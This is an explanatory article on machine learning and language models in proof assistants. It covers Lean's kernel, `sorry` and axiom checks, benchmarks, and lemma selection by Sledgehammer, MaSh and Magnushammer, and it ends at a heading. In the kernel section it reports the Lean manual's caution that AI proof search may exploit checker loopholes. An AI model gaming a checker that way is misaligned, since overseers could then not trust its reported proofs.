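# Large language models in interactive theorem proving, from lemma selection to whole proofs

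## What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant, also called an interactive theorem prover, is software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could do this check in principle, but it has far too many steps to be practical, so a computer does it.

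Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, and then led the effort to formalize his proof. The formalization took about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. Until about 2020, machine learning helped with such work mainly by suggesting which proven facts might be useful for the next small step. Large language models now write whole proofs. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its models had produced in 11 days. Nobody will read a proof that long, so its value depends on exactly what the software has checked.

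Three proof assistants come up most often in this work. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians, according to Hales. Isabelle dates from 1986 and has a large archive of formalized mathematics, but its best-known use is in verifying software. In 2009 an Australian team used it to prove that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Computer scientists use Rocq, until recently named Coq, to reason about programs and programming languages, and mathematicians used it for the first big formalizations, including that of the four-colour theorem in 2005.

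### The square root of 2, on paper and in Lean

The usual first example is the theorem that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. It is the first theorem in *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 well-known theorems and their formal proofs, and it has entries there from 13 systems.

On paper, the proof that √2 is irrational takes a few lines. Suppose that √2 = n/m, with the fraction in lowest terms. Squaring gives 2m² = n², so n² is even. Then n is even too, because the square of an odd number is odd. Write n = 2k. The equation becomes 2m² = 4k², or m² = 2k², so m is even for the same reason. Now 2 divides both m and n, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction is in lowest terms.

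Here is one way to state the theorem in Lean:

```
theorem sqrt_two_irrational :
    ¬ ∃ m n : ℕ, 2*m^2 = n^2 ∧ Nat.Coprime m n
```

The symbols ¬, ∃ and ∧ mean "not", "there exist" and "and", and ℕ is the set of natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The statement means that no coprime natural numbers m and n (numbers with no common factor above 1) satisfy 2m² = n².

The line contains no square root or fraction, and a person has to judge whether it expresses the theorem. Without the condition that m and n are coprime, the statement would be false, since m = n = 0 satisfies the equation. Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics for Lean, defines a real number as irrational if it equals no rational number. With that definition, the theorem can be stated more literally as `Irrational √2`, but the reader then has to trust the definition.

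A statement is also separate from its proof. *Irrationality of √2*, a page from an online collection of alternative Lean proofs, gives three proofs of the same formal statement. The first is close to the argument above. The second shows that 2 divides one side of the equation an even number of times and the other side an odd number of times. The third is valid but meant as a joke. It starts from the identity (18 + 17√2)³ + (18 − 17√2)³ = 42³. If √2 were rational, this would be a sum of two rational cubes equal to a third, which would contradict Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 3. Someone who only wants to know whether √2 is irrational can ignore these differences, as long as they read the statement and know that a proof exists.

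### Goals and tactics

The proof assistant displays a goal, which consists of a statement still to be proved and the assumptions available at that point in the proof. The user types a tactic, a command that either proves the goal or replaces it with simpler ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

*My First Lean 4 Proof the Irrationality of Sqrt 2* (2026), a blog tutorial whose author worked with the AI coding tool Claude Code, goes through the example step by step. The first tactic, `rintro`, assumes that m and n exist and names the two facts about them, the equation and the coprimality. The goal is now `False`, which means deriving a contradiction. The tactic `have` adds an intermediate fact, here that 2 divides n², and opens a small goal to prove it. To conclude that 2 also divides n, the tutorial cites `Nat.Prime.dvd_of_dvd_pow`, a Mathlib lemma (a proved statement used to prove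 others), for the fact that a prime number that divides a power also divides its base. The tactic `obtain` then replaces n by 2k everywhere.

The next algebraic step, which a person would barely notice, needs two tactics. `linarith` handles linear arithmetic but does not expand (2k)², so `ring_nf` must first rewrite it as 4k². From 2m² = 4k², the same lemma shows that 2 divides m. Another library lemma, that two numbers with a common divisor above 1 are not coprime, closes the last goal.

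The tutorial also runs a version without the lines that show that 2 divides m. Lean rejects the file with an error at the final line, which cites `hm`, a fact the file never establishes. On paper, a writer could replace that half of the argument with the word "similarly", and most readers would accept it.

### The kernel

Tactics can be complex programs, and complex programs have bugs, so Lean relies only on its kernel to determine whether a proof is correct. The kernel is a small program at the centre of the system that does nothing except check finished proofs.

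The mechanism uses an idea from logic, which is to treat a statement as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type, much as 3 is an object of the type ℕ. Each tactic builds part of such an object, which is a long expression called a proof term. The kernel works out the type of the finished term and accepts the theorem if that type matches the statement the user wrote. A faulty tactic may therefore fail or build a term that the kernel rejects, but it cannot make a false theorem pass, as Lean's reference manual points out. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, adds that the kernel is small enough for outsiders to reimplement, so a second program can check the same proof independently.

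A proof assistant separates finding a proof from checking one, which is why language models fit into it so easily. A model may guess, misremember a lemma or write nonsense nine times out of ten, but this only wastes time, because the kernel checks its output like any other. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's description of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives way only when forced. On his account, Lean mechanizes the sceptic. Friedman thinks this is a poor substitute for human scepticism, since a person who accepts a theorem because Lean has verified it is still deferring to an authority.

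Apart from errors in the kernel itself, which are rare but do occur, two gaps remain. One is easy to detect. Lean's placeholder `sorry` stands in for any missing proof. A file that contains it still compiles, with a warning, so users can set out the main steps first and fill them in later. But a theorem may look finished while a lemma somewhere beneath it rests on a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing every axiom, or unproved assumption, on which a theorem depends. For the tutorial's proof, it lists `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are the standard axioms of Lean's logic. A hidden `sorry` would add `sorryAx` to the list. The entry `Lean.trustCompiler` means that part of the proof relies on running compiled code, so anyone who accepts the theorem has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Any other name means that someone has added their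 own assumption, and the theorem can be trusted only if that assumption can.

The other gap is the meaning of the statement, which no command can check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to separate the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem says. The kernel checks only the proof. The same page distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit any weakness in the system. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is harsh but sensible, because a program that searches for anything the checker will accept can find a loophole even if no one intended to deceive.

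### Why formal proofs are long

The tutorial's proof is short partly because its statement avoids real numbers. Richard (2025), in *Feedback on proof of `Irrational √2`*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, started from the literal statement, and most of his main proof was bookkeeping. In Lean, the real number 2, the rational number 2 and the natural number 2 are different objects, though a mathematician moves between them without noticing. Richard, who had been learning Lean for a few months, had to carry the equation 2 = r² from the real numbers to the rationals, the integers and finally the natural numbers before he could use the argument about even numbers.

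More experienced users then shortened the proof. Richard had used nine tactics to derive n² = 2k² by substitution and cancellation, and they reduced these to two. They could do this because they knew which tactics were strong enough and what the library already contained, not because they had found a better mathematical idea. One of them pointed out that Mathlib has the whole theorem as `irrational_sqrt_two`.

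*Gaps in the rational numbers*, part of a Lean companion to Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, shows how much detail the tactics hide. A single line of the source takes the proof from (2k)² = 2q² to q² = 2k². The page also displays the term that the tactic built for the kernel, which fills well over a hundred lines and has separate entries for facts such as 2 + (−2) = 0.

Isabelle users face a similar choice of how much to write out. *What does a formal proof look like?*, from the research group Trustworthy Systems, shows two proofs about the square root of an arbitrary prime, both of which Isabelle accepts. One states each intermediate fact, so a patient reader can follow it. The other is only a list of commands, which is quicker to type but almost unreadable.

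Formal proofs would be longer still without a library. Mathlib, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, by Hales's count of October 2026. Anyone can cite any of them in a new proof, but they have to find it first, and this was the early bottleneck. Mathlib has six versions of the fact that an irrational number plus a rational one is irrational, depending on which number comes first and whether the rational one is given as a rational, an integer or a natural number. Lemma names follow conventions that take time to learn, and the names can change between releases. Lean's `exact?` tactic searches for a lemma that closes the current goal, but it can be slow because it has to scan much of the library, and it is little help when the goal needs several lemmas together. A schoolchild could follow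 the mathematics of the lemma about primes and powers, but it is hard to know that someone has already proved it, and under what name.

Premise selection means choosing lemmas that are likely to help prove a given goal. It suited machine learning well because every finished proof in a library records which lemmas it used. It is also the first step in a hammer, a tool that selects lemmas and passes them to automated provers, which then search for a proof.

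### How researchers measure progress

Two collections of problems are the usual benchmarks. *MiniF2F* (2021) introduced miniF2F, a set of 488 formal problem statements for use across several proof assistants. *Psychometric-Based Evaluation for Theorem Proving with Large Language Models* (2025) traces these problems to school and undergraduate courses and to competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *PutnamBench* (2024), Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues introduced a benchmark of the same name with 640 theorems from the Putnam, the leading undergraduate competition in North America. They stated all of the theorems by hand in Lean and Isabelle, and many of them in Rocq.

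Scores on both are usually reported as pass@k, the share of problems for which the proof assistant accepts at least one of the system's k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 5%, 32 attempts give about an 81% chance of success. Allowing many attempts is fairly reasonable here, because the proof assistant identifies the valid proof and no person has to sift through the failures. Still, pass@32 and pass@1 are different measurements. Even "one attempt" can mean a single written proof for one system and a search through thousands of steps for another.

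A benchmark also depends on the accuracy of its formal statements. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the formal and English versions of the miniF2F problems and found discrepancies in more than half. They corrected the set and tested systems on the full task of translating a problem from English into Lean and then proving it. The best accuracy was 70%, against 40% on the original set. Researchers had been reporting scores on these problems for four years. Every accepted proof was a valid proof of the formal statement, but that statement did not always match the English problem.

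A report that an AI system has proved a theorem in Lean leaves several questions open. One is whether a person, a search tool or the model itself chose the lemmas, and whether the model had to invent some that no library contained. Another is how much people did, from writing the statement and planning the proof to stepping in when the system got stuck. A third is exactly which statement the proof establishes, which axioms it relies on, and which kernel checked it.

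## Sledgehammer and MaSh: recommending lemmas to automated provers

When someone proves a theorem with Sledgehammer, software chooses the lemmas and the person does nearly everything else. Sledgehammer is the hammer that comes with Isabelle. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) traces it to work by Jia Meng and colleagues in 2006, and describes it as the first hammer and still the most successful. The user states a goal and types one command, and Sledgehammer searches for 30 seconds by default. If it succeeds, it displays a short piece of proof the user can insert into the file.

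### One call, step by step

Blanchette, Greenaway and colleagues (2016), in *A Learning-Based Fact Selector for Isabelle/HOL*, give an example about lists:

```
map f xs = ys ⟹ zip (rev xs) (rev ys) = rev (zip xs ys)
```

Here `map f xs` applies f to every element of the list xs, `rev` reverses a list, and `zip` pairs up the elements of two lists. Suppose that ys is `map f xs`. The goal is to show that reversing xs and ys and then pairing them up gives the same result as pairing them up and then reversing.

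Sledgehammer first selects premises. For this goal, it keeps 1,000 of the many thousands of lemmas available. Automated provers need this help because every extra lemma gives them more formulas to combine. *Hammering towards QED* (Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2016), a survey of hammers, describes a test on 1,000 problems from the library of Mizar, another proof assistant. The problems averaged about 41,000 formulas each. With 30 seconds per problem, the prover E solved 2% of them, but it solved 15% when a simple filter first removed most of the formulas.

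Sledgehammer then translates the statements into the provers' logic. Isabelle's usual logic is higher-order, so a statement can refer to "every function" as easily as to "every number". Most automated provers work in first-order logic, where "every" can refer only to objects. Sledgehammer therefore treats functions as objects and adds a symbol `app`, so that "f applied to x" becomes `app(f, x)`. It also has to encode types, or a prover might put a number where a list belongs.

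Sledgehammer then runs several provers, including first-order logic specialists such as E, SPASS and Vampire, and SMT solvers such as Z3 and CVC4, which also have built-in procedures for arithmetic. Each prover makes a series of short attempts with different settings and numbers of lemmas. SPASS, for example, receives between 50 and 1,000 lemmas, depending on the attempt. With fewer lemmas, a prover can search for longer proofs in the same time, but it is more likely to lack a lemma it needs.

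In the example, SPASS quickly finds a proof that uses only the lemmas ranked 5th and 17th. The lemma `zip_rev` gives the desired equation for any two lists of equal length, and `length_map` states that applying a function to every element of a list doesn't change its length. Sledgehammer also reruns the prover with fewer lemmas to see whether any are unnecessary.

The last step is proof reconstruction. Isabelle's kernel does not accept proofs directly from external provers, so Sledgehammer usually passes the remaining lemmas to `metis`, a small prover inside Isabelle whose every step goes through the kernel. `metis` has to find the proof again, but this is much easier with two lemmas than with 1,000. The powerful external provers therefore serve mainly to pick lemmas. A bug in one of them or in the translation cannot make Isabelle accept a false theorem, just as a faulty tactic cannot in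 Lean.

### Choosing lemmas by their symbols

Sledgehammer's original filter is called MePo, after Meng and Lawrence Paulson. It starts with a set of known symbols, namely those in the goal, and gives each lemma a score of roughly

```
k / (k + u)
```

where k is the number of known symbols in the lemma and u is the number of unknown ones. MePo selects every lemma with a perfect score and some of the other high scorers. It adds their symbols to the known set, recalculates the scores, and repeats this until it has enough lemmas. The real program has several refinements, such as giving rare symbols more weight.

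This works best when the goal contains a rare symbol. If every symbol is common, hundreds of lemmas look equally relevant. MePo can also miss an essential lemma that introduces new symbols. Blanchette and colleagues take an example from Paulson's verification of cryptographic protocols, where the goal is `used [] ⊆ used evs`, meaning that anything in use before the first event of a protocol run is still in use later. A straightforward proof needs four lemmas. One of them, `used_Nil`, shares two symbols with the goal but contains three others, so the rough formula gives it 2/5. MePo ranked it 3,742nd, so no prover received it and Sledgehammer failed.

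### Learning from earlier proofs

MePo does not learn from earlier proofs, so it would make the same mistake on the next protocol even if the user had meanwhile proved ten similar goals with `used_Nil`. *MaSh* (Machine Learning for Sledgehammer; Kühlwein, Blanchette and colleagues, 2013) introduced a filter that learns from such proofs. For the goal above, the 2016 version of the filter ranked all four lemmas among its first 35.

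MaSh is based on the assumption that statements with similar features tend to have similar proofs. A statement's features include its symbols, small combinations of symbols such as `map` applied to `transpose`, its types, and the Isabelle theory (file) that contains it. MaSh records the features of every proved statement and the lemmas used in its proof. It leaves out proofs with more than 20 lemmas, because these often come from automatic procedures, such as Isabelle's procedure for integer arithmetic, which routinely uses over 200.

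The 2016 version ranks lemmas in two ways. One is naive Bayes, which estimates how probable it is that a proof of the goal will use a given lemma. Its formula needs the following notation:

- γ is the goal, φ is a lemma, and f is a feature.
- F(γ) is the set of features of the goal.
- F⁺(φ) is the set of features of φ, together with those of every statement whose proof used φ.
- t(φ) is the number of recorded proofs that used φ.
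- s(φ, f) is the number of those proofs whose statement had the feature f.
- w(f) is the weight of f, equal to ln(N/N_f), where N is the number of statements in the library and N_f is the number that have the feature f. Rare features therefore weigh more.

The score of φ for the goal γ is

```
  30 · ln t(φ)
+ Σ w(f) · ln(5 · s(φ,f) / t(φ))                for f in both F(γ) and F⁺(φ)
+ 0.2 · Σ w(f) · ln(1 − (s(φ,f) − 1) / t(φ))    for f in F⁺(φ) but not in F(γ)
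− 18 · Σ w(f)                                   for f in F(γ) but not in F⁺(φ)
```

The term 30 · ln t(φ) favours lemmas that many proofs have used. The ratio s(φ, f)/t(φ) is the share of φ's past uses in which the statement being proved had feature f, so a lemma scores higher if it has mostly been used for goals like this one. Its score drops slightly if its past uses typically involved a feature that the goal lacks, and drops by a much larger amount, 18 · w(f), for each feature of the goal that never appeared in those uses.

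The formula comes from Bayes's rule, with sums of logarithms in place of products of small probabilities. It is "naive" because it treats features as independent even though they are not. For example, any statement with `map` applied to `transpose` also contains `map`. The developers chose the constants 30, 5, 0.2 and −18 by experiment.

The other method, k nearest neighbours, looks for the k proved statements most similar to the goal and recommends the lemmas from their proofs. The nearness of a statement χ to the goal is

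```
n(χ,γ) = Σ w(f)⁶        for f in both F(χ) and F(γ)
```

Write Π(χ) for the set of lemmas that the proof of χ used, and |Π(χ)| for their number. The score of φ is then

```
2.7 · Σ n(χ,γ) / |Π(χ)|     for each neighbour χ whose proof used φ
+ n(φ,γ)                    if φ is itself one of the neighbours
```

Dividing by |Π(χ)| makes a neighbour whose proof uses two lemmas add more to each lemma's score than one whose proof uses twenty. MaSh starts with k = 0 and increases k until enough lemmas have a score above zero.

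### A worked example with invented counts

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a library contains 1,000 statements, of which 50 contain `rev`, 20 contain `zip` and 200 contain `+`. The weights are then ln 20 ≈ 3.00, ln 50 ≈ 3.91 and ln 5 ≈ 1.61. The goal has only two features, `rev` and `zip`, and there are three candidate lemmas:

| Lemma | Proofs that used it, t | With `rev` | With `zip` | With `+` |
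|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on reversing zipped lists | 20 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| B, that reversing a list twice restores it | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| C, that a + b = b + a | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The naive Bayes scores are:

- A: 30 · ln 20 + 3.00 · ln(5 · 16/20) + 3.91 · ln(5 · 5/20) ≈ 89.9 + 4.2 + 0.9 ≈ 94.9
- B: 30 · ln 10 + 3.00 · ln(5 · 10/10) + 3.91 · ln(5 · 1/10) ≈ 69.1 + 4.8 − 2.7 ≈ 71.2
- C: 30 · ln 100 + 0.2 · 1.61 · ln(1 − 99/100) − 18 · (3.00 + 3.91) ≈ 138.2 − 1.5 − 124.3 ≈ 12.3

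Lemma C is by far the most popular, but it ranks last because no one has ever used it for a goal about `rev` or `zip`. Although Lemma B does not mention `zip`, it avoids the large penalty because the proof of one earlier theorem containing `zip` used it.

For the nearest-neighbour score, suppose that A and X are the only statements in the library with both `rev` and `zip`, and that k = 2. They are the two neighbours, each with nearness n = 3.00⁶ + 3.91⁶ ≈ 4,300. The proof of X used A and B, while the proof of A used none of the three lemmas. Lemma A scores 2.7n/2 + n = 2.35n, B scores 2.7n/2 = 1.35n, and C scores 0. The two methods give the same order here, but in a real library they often differ, and MaSh combines their results.

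MaSh also gives some weight to how close a lemma is to the goal in the file, because a lemma the user has just proved is often what the next goal needs, even though few proofs have used it yet. A combined filter called MeSh gives equal weight to MePo and MaSh.

### How much the learning helped

Blanchette and colleagues tested the filters on 4,896 lemmas from six large Isabelle developments, on subjects from cryptographic protocols to probability theory. They went through each development in order and let MaSh learn only from earlier proofs, as if a user were trying Sledgehammer on each new lemma. They gave four provers 10 seconds per attempt and between 16 and 2,048 selected lemmas.

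They also used Judgment Day, a benchmark of goals from seven Isabelle theories that includes many intermediate steps of longer proofs. Here six provers ran for 30 seconds on each of 1,230 goals.

| Filter | Lemmas from six developments | Judgment Day goals |
|---|---|---|
| MePo | 48.5% | 801 (65%) |
| MaSh | 60.3% | 885 (72%) |
| MeSh | 60.2% | 919 (75%) |
| Any of the three | 66.1% | 943 (77%) |

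The MaSh and MeSh figures for the six developments use naive Bayes alone. MaSh also needed fewer lemmas, with its best result for a single selection size coming at 181, against 724 for MePo. MaSh's advantage over MePo was less consistent on Judgment Day, where E and Vampire did slightly worse with MaSh. In the original 2013 test on that benchmark, MaSh had trailed MePo overall, 63.0% to 65.6%, while their combination reached 69.8%. Kühlwein and colleagues pointed out that Judgment Day offered little to learn from and that developers had tuned Sledgehammer and MePo on it for years.

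The 66.1% is an upper limit on what a user would see, because it counts a lemma as proved if any of 300 combinations of filter, prover and selection size succeeds. The best twelve combinations, which a 12-core computer could run in 10 seconds, proved 58.9%. With MePo alone, the best twelve proved 46.0%, so learning still helps under realistic limits.

The success rate in daily work was lower. Between September 2013 and June 2014, 23 users at NICTA, the Australian centre behind the seL4 proof, let Sledgehammer log their calls. It proved 36% of about 3,200 goals. Unfinished developments are harder than finished ones, since useful lemmas may be missing and some goals may be false. The rate was 38% for people who used MeSh and 33% for those who used MePo, but the users had chosen their own filters and were too few to support a conclusion. MaSh was also slow at first. With all 59,000 seL4 facts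 loaded, it took two minutes to choose lemmas, before the developers cut the time to 12.5 seconds.

*Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) later reported a still lower figure. Sledgehammer on its own, with nearly default settings, proved 25.7% of 3,000 theorems drawn at random from Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs.

### HOL(y)Hammer

The same method works in other proof assistants. HOL(y)Hammer is a hammer for HOL Light and HOL4, whose logic is close to Isabelle's. Its main test was on Flyspeck, the project led by Hales to prove the Kepler conjecture formally. The system attempted 14,185 Flyspeck theorems in their original order, and after each attempt it learned from the human proof and from any proofs it had found itself. In 2012 a combination of 14 methods proved 39% of them. *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* (Kaliszyk and Urban, 2014) reports 47%, with 14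 processes running in parallel for 30 seconds. One of the largest improvements in this period came from a few lines of code that gave rare features more weight in the nearest-neighbour method.

Gauthier and Kaliszyk (2015), in *Premise Selection and External Provers for HOL4*, adapted the system to HOL4 and tested it on 13,910 statements from the standard library. Three provers with 30 seconds each proved 50.5% of them. When given exactly the lemmas from the human proofs, the provers proved 46.8%, so the lemmas people use are not always the best ones for an automated prover. `metis` reconstructed 95.6% of Vampire's proofs within a second.

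Some of the machine's proofs were better than the human ones. In Flyspeck, the human proof that every face of a polyhedron is a polyhedron took 23 lines, but HOL(y)Hammer found one that combines four known lemmas. In Mizar, a similar system replaced a 534-line proof with one that cites five facts. The human proof had repeated a long argument for a symmetrical case, which the software derived from the case already proved.

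Proving half of the theorems in a library is much less than half of the work. *Hammering towards QED* reports that automated provers could prove 51% of the theorems in the Mizar library when given roughly the right lemmas, but the human proofs of those theorems made up only about 23% of the library's lines of proof. *The Isabelle ENIGMA* (2022) reports that Vampire and ENIGMA proved 75% of the Mizar theorems, with longer time limits and a mixture of human and learned premise selection. ENIGMA uses machine learning to guide the prover's own search.

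### The square root of 2 with Sledgehammer

Jiang and colleagues show how a person would prove that √2 is irrational with Sledgehammer. The person writes the usual argument as a series of statements and calls Sledgehammer after each one. For example, the line

```
then have "even a" sledgehammer
```

becomes

```
then have "even a" by (smt (z3) even_power oddE)
```

Here `smt` is an Isabelle proof method that rechecks the work of an SMT solver, and `even_power` and `oddE` are library lemmas about even and odd numbers. The full proof assumes that √2 is rational and then has nine steps:

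| The person writes | Sledgehammer adds |
|---|---|
| √2 = a/b, where a and b are coprime integers and b ≠ 0 | `metis` with two lemmas |
| 2 = a²/b² | `smt` with three lemmas |
| b² ≠ 0 | `fastforce` |
| 2b² = a² | `smt` with nine lemmas and the fact 2 = a²/b² |
| a is even | `smt` with two lemmas |
| a = 2c for some integer c | `blast` |
| b² = 2c² | `auto` |
| b is even | `smt` with two lemmas |
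| contradiction | `fastforce` |

The general-purpose Isabelle tactics `fastforce`, `blast` and `auto` needed no extra lemmas here. The step from 2 = a²/b² to 2b² = a², which is just multiplication by b², needed the most, with nine lemmas about fractions, numerals and the conversion of integers to real numbers. A person would have found it tedious to look these up. The user does not need to know any lemma names here, whereas in the Lean tutorial the user had to know the name of the lemma about primes and powers.

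But the person supplied every statement in the left-hand column, including the ideas of arguing by contradiction, taking a fraction in lowest terms and checking whether a and b are even. Sledgehammer only proved the steps between these statements, and the person had to make each step small enough for it to prove.

### What limits hammers

When Sledgehammer translates a goal for the provers, it leaves out the function application symbol `app` where it seems unnecessary, because writing it everywhere makes formulas long and slows the provers down. This usually helps, but it makes some goals impossible to prove.

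Types cause a similar problem. Encoding them fully could slow the provers almost to a halt, so until 2011 Sledgehammer left out most type information, which made its translation unsound. For instance, Isabelle has a rule that every truth value is either true or false. Without types, the rule says that everything is either true or false. This implies that only two objects exist, and a prover can derive false statements from it. Sledgehammer had to omit such rules, which ruled out some proofs by cases. Paulson (2022), in *Sledgehammer*, recalls that the early version regularly returned "proofs" that could not be run. Newer translations are sound and add type information only where it is needed.

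Induction is a more basic obstacle. The principle of induction applies to every property of the natural numbers, but first-order logic cannot express "every property" directly, so someone has to choose the property first. *Hammering towards QED* illustrates this with an exercise that the mathematician Lasse Rempe-Gillen proposed in 2014. The exercise is to show that if a function f on the real numbers satisfies f(x) > x for all x, then applying f repeatedly to any starting number gives a sequence that tends to infinity. Joachim Breitner formalized the proof in Isabelle after adding the missing assumption that f is continuous.

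Sledgehammer could prove 11 of the 16 statements in Breitner's proof. It could not prove the theorem itself, or that the sequence never decreases, which requires induction. Once Breitner had set up the induction, Sledgehammer proved every statement inside it. It also failed to show that if the sequence has a limit L, then applying f to each term gives a sequence with limit f(L). This step involves reasoning about a function as an object, where the translation to first-order logic is weakest.

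Reconstruction can also fail. `metis` must find the proof again every time Isabelle processes the file, and it sometimes takes too long or breaks after a small change. It also has no built-in arithmetic, so it may not be able to repeat an SMT solver's reasoning. The `smt` method can, but it may need Z3 on the user's computer. Sledgehammer can also write a longer proof with intermediate steps and use a suitable method for each. One evaluation found that over 99% of reconstructions succeeded with all these techniques combined, so reconstruction failure is now a minor limitation.

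Premise selection is still imprecise. Lagrange's theorem, a basic result of group theory with a 30-line Mizar proof, relates the size of a finite group to that of any subgroup. SPASS can prove it from exactly the 25 premises needed, but not when the standard translation adds 135 formulas about types. No filter could select exactly those 25 premises.

A hammer's most important limit is that it recommends only lemmas that already exist. Kaliszyk and Urban took reuse about as far as it can go by recording some 1.7 billion inference steps in the Flyspeck proofs and searching them for useful intermediate results that no one had named. Adding the best of these to the library helped the provers, but every one came from an existing proof. An automated prover derives new formulas as it searches, but it discards them if the search fails. If a proof needs a general lemma that nobody has stated, or a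 stronger claim that makes an induction work, a person has to think of it.

### Sledgehammer in 2025 and 2026

Sledgehammer is still part of Isabelle, and its developers continue to improve it. In January 2025 they replaced the solver CVC4 with its successor, cvc5 (Makarius, 2025, *move from CVC4 to cvc5*). *Printing of dummy terms in syntax translations* (Stevens, July 2026) describes work on the code that adds types to the proofs Sledgehammer prints, so that Isabelle reads each formula back with its original type.

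*Sledgehammering without ATPs* (Desharnais and Blanchette, 2025) makes a larger change. It adds a mode that works without external provers, in which Isabelle's own proof methods try the selected lemmas directly. The idea comes from Magnushammer, which uses a language model to select the lemmas. Since the goal never leaves Isabelle, nothing can be lost in translating it for an external prover. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is to show that an operation that combines two lists element by element is associative. Isabelle's standard methods ran out of time, as did Sledgehammer with its external provers, but the new mode found a proof. The two modes together solve more goals than the external provers alone, so the new mode supplements the old pipeline.

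## Magnushammer and LeanHammer: choosing lemmas with a language model

MaSh scores lemmas by features its developers chose, such as the symbols and types in a statement. *Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023) replaced these features with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. The network takes goals and lemmas as text, as Isabelle displays them, and learns from past proofs which parts matter.

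### Goals and lemmas as vectors

The transformer turns each piece of text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The relevance of a lemma to a goal is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

```
s(q,k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)
```

Here q is the goal's vector and k is the lemma's vector. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A lemma's vector does not depend on the goal, so the software can compute it once and store it. For each new goal, it runs the network once and looks for the nearest stored vectors.

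The network learns to place the vectors usefully through contrastive training. Each example consists of a goal, a positive (a lemma that a known proof of the goal used) and K negatives (lemmas that it did not use). The loss, which training tries to make small, is

```
L = −ln [ exp(s(q,k₊)/τ) / ( exp(s(q,k₊)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q,kᵢ)/τ) ) ]     for i = 1, …, K
```

where k₊ is the vector of the positive, the kᵢ are those of the negatives, and τ is a small fixed number called the temperature. This is the standard InfoNCE loss, which both Magnushammer and LeanHammer adapt, although their papers print it without the logarithm.

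Suppose τ = 0.05 and two negatives have similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 to the goal. If the positive has a similarity of 0.8, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻² + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.13. If the positive has a similarity of only 0.6, one negative is closer to the goal than the positive is, and the loss rises to about 2.14. Training then adjusts the network to bring the goal and the positive closer together and push the negatives away.

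Mikuła and colleagues built 1.1 million positive pairs from Isabelle's standard library and the Archive of Formal Proofs by pairing the goal before each proof step with every lemma that the step cited. The negatives are less certain, because a lemma that one proof did not use might still work in another proof of the same goal. To reduce the number of mislabelled negatives, they ran Sledgehammer on the intermediate statements and added the lemmas from any alternative proofs it found. This took 150,000 processor hours and yielded another 3.3 million pairs, so Sledgehammer, which Magnushammer competes with, produced three quarters of Magnushammer's training data.

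Each training batch contained 256 goals, and each goal was paired with one positive lemma. The negatives for each goal were the 255 positives from the other goals and 768 more lemmas sampled from the library.

### Magnushammer: retrieval and reranking

A typical Isabelle goal has between 30,000 and 50,000 lemmas available. Magnushammer first retrieves the 1,024 whose vectors are nearest to the goal's. This is fast, but the network has to compress each lemma into a vector without using the goal. In the second stage, reranking, the network takes the goal and one lemma together and estimates the probability that the lemma is relevant. This is more accurate but much slower, since each of the 1,024 pairs needs its own run. The negatives used to train this stage are harder than those for the first, because they come from the unused lemmas that the first stage ranked highest. With a model of 38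 million parameters, reranking raised the share of test theorems proved only from 54.2% to 56.3%.

Magnushammer then gives the lemmas to Isabelle's own tactics, without using any external prover. It tries the top lemma alone, then the top two, the top four and so on up to 1,024, with a limit of two seconds per attempt.

The main test was on PISA, a benchmark of 1,000 theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs. Mikuła and colleagues had removed these theorems from the training data. Magnushammer proved 59.5% of them in a single step, and Sledgehammer proved 38.3%. The same tactics proved 30.6% when they used lemmas chosen by BM25, a standard keyword search with no training. On the miniF2F test problems, Magnushammer proved 34.0%, against 10.4% for Sledgehammer and 20.9% for Sledgehammer with some added heuristics.

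Magnushammer seems to have had a larger computing budget than Sledgehammer. Its budget was 36 tactics × 14 list lengths × 2 seconds, or about 1,000 seconds. Mikuła and colleagues estimated Sledgehammer's as its time limit multiplied by 10 processor cores, which comes to 300 seconds at the default limit of 30. Sledgehammer still trailed when they raised the limit to 80 seconds, which gave it a budget of 800. Magnushammer's advantage did not depend on a large model, since it proved 40.7% of PISA even with a one-layer network of under a million parameters.

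Magnushammer also improved Thor, a system in which a language model writes proof steps and calls Sledgehammer to fill gaps. Replacing Sledgehammer with Magnushammer raised Thor's success rate on PISA from 57.0% to 71.0%. These results are now out of date, because the comparison used the Sledgehammer from Isabelle 2021-1, before it gained its own mode without external provers.

Magnushammer's proofs are harder to read because no external prover has removed the unnecessary lemmas. For one theorem in algebra, Sledgehammer's proof cites two lemmas and Magnushammer's cites eight. For a lemma in complex geometry that Sledgehammer could not prove in 60 seconds, Magnushammer found a one-line proof that cites 19 lemmas.

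### A training set for a hammer

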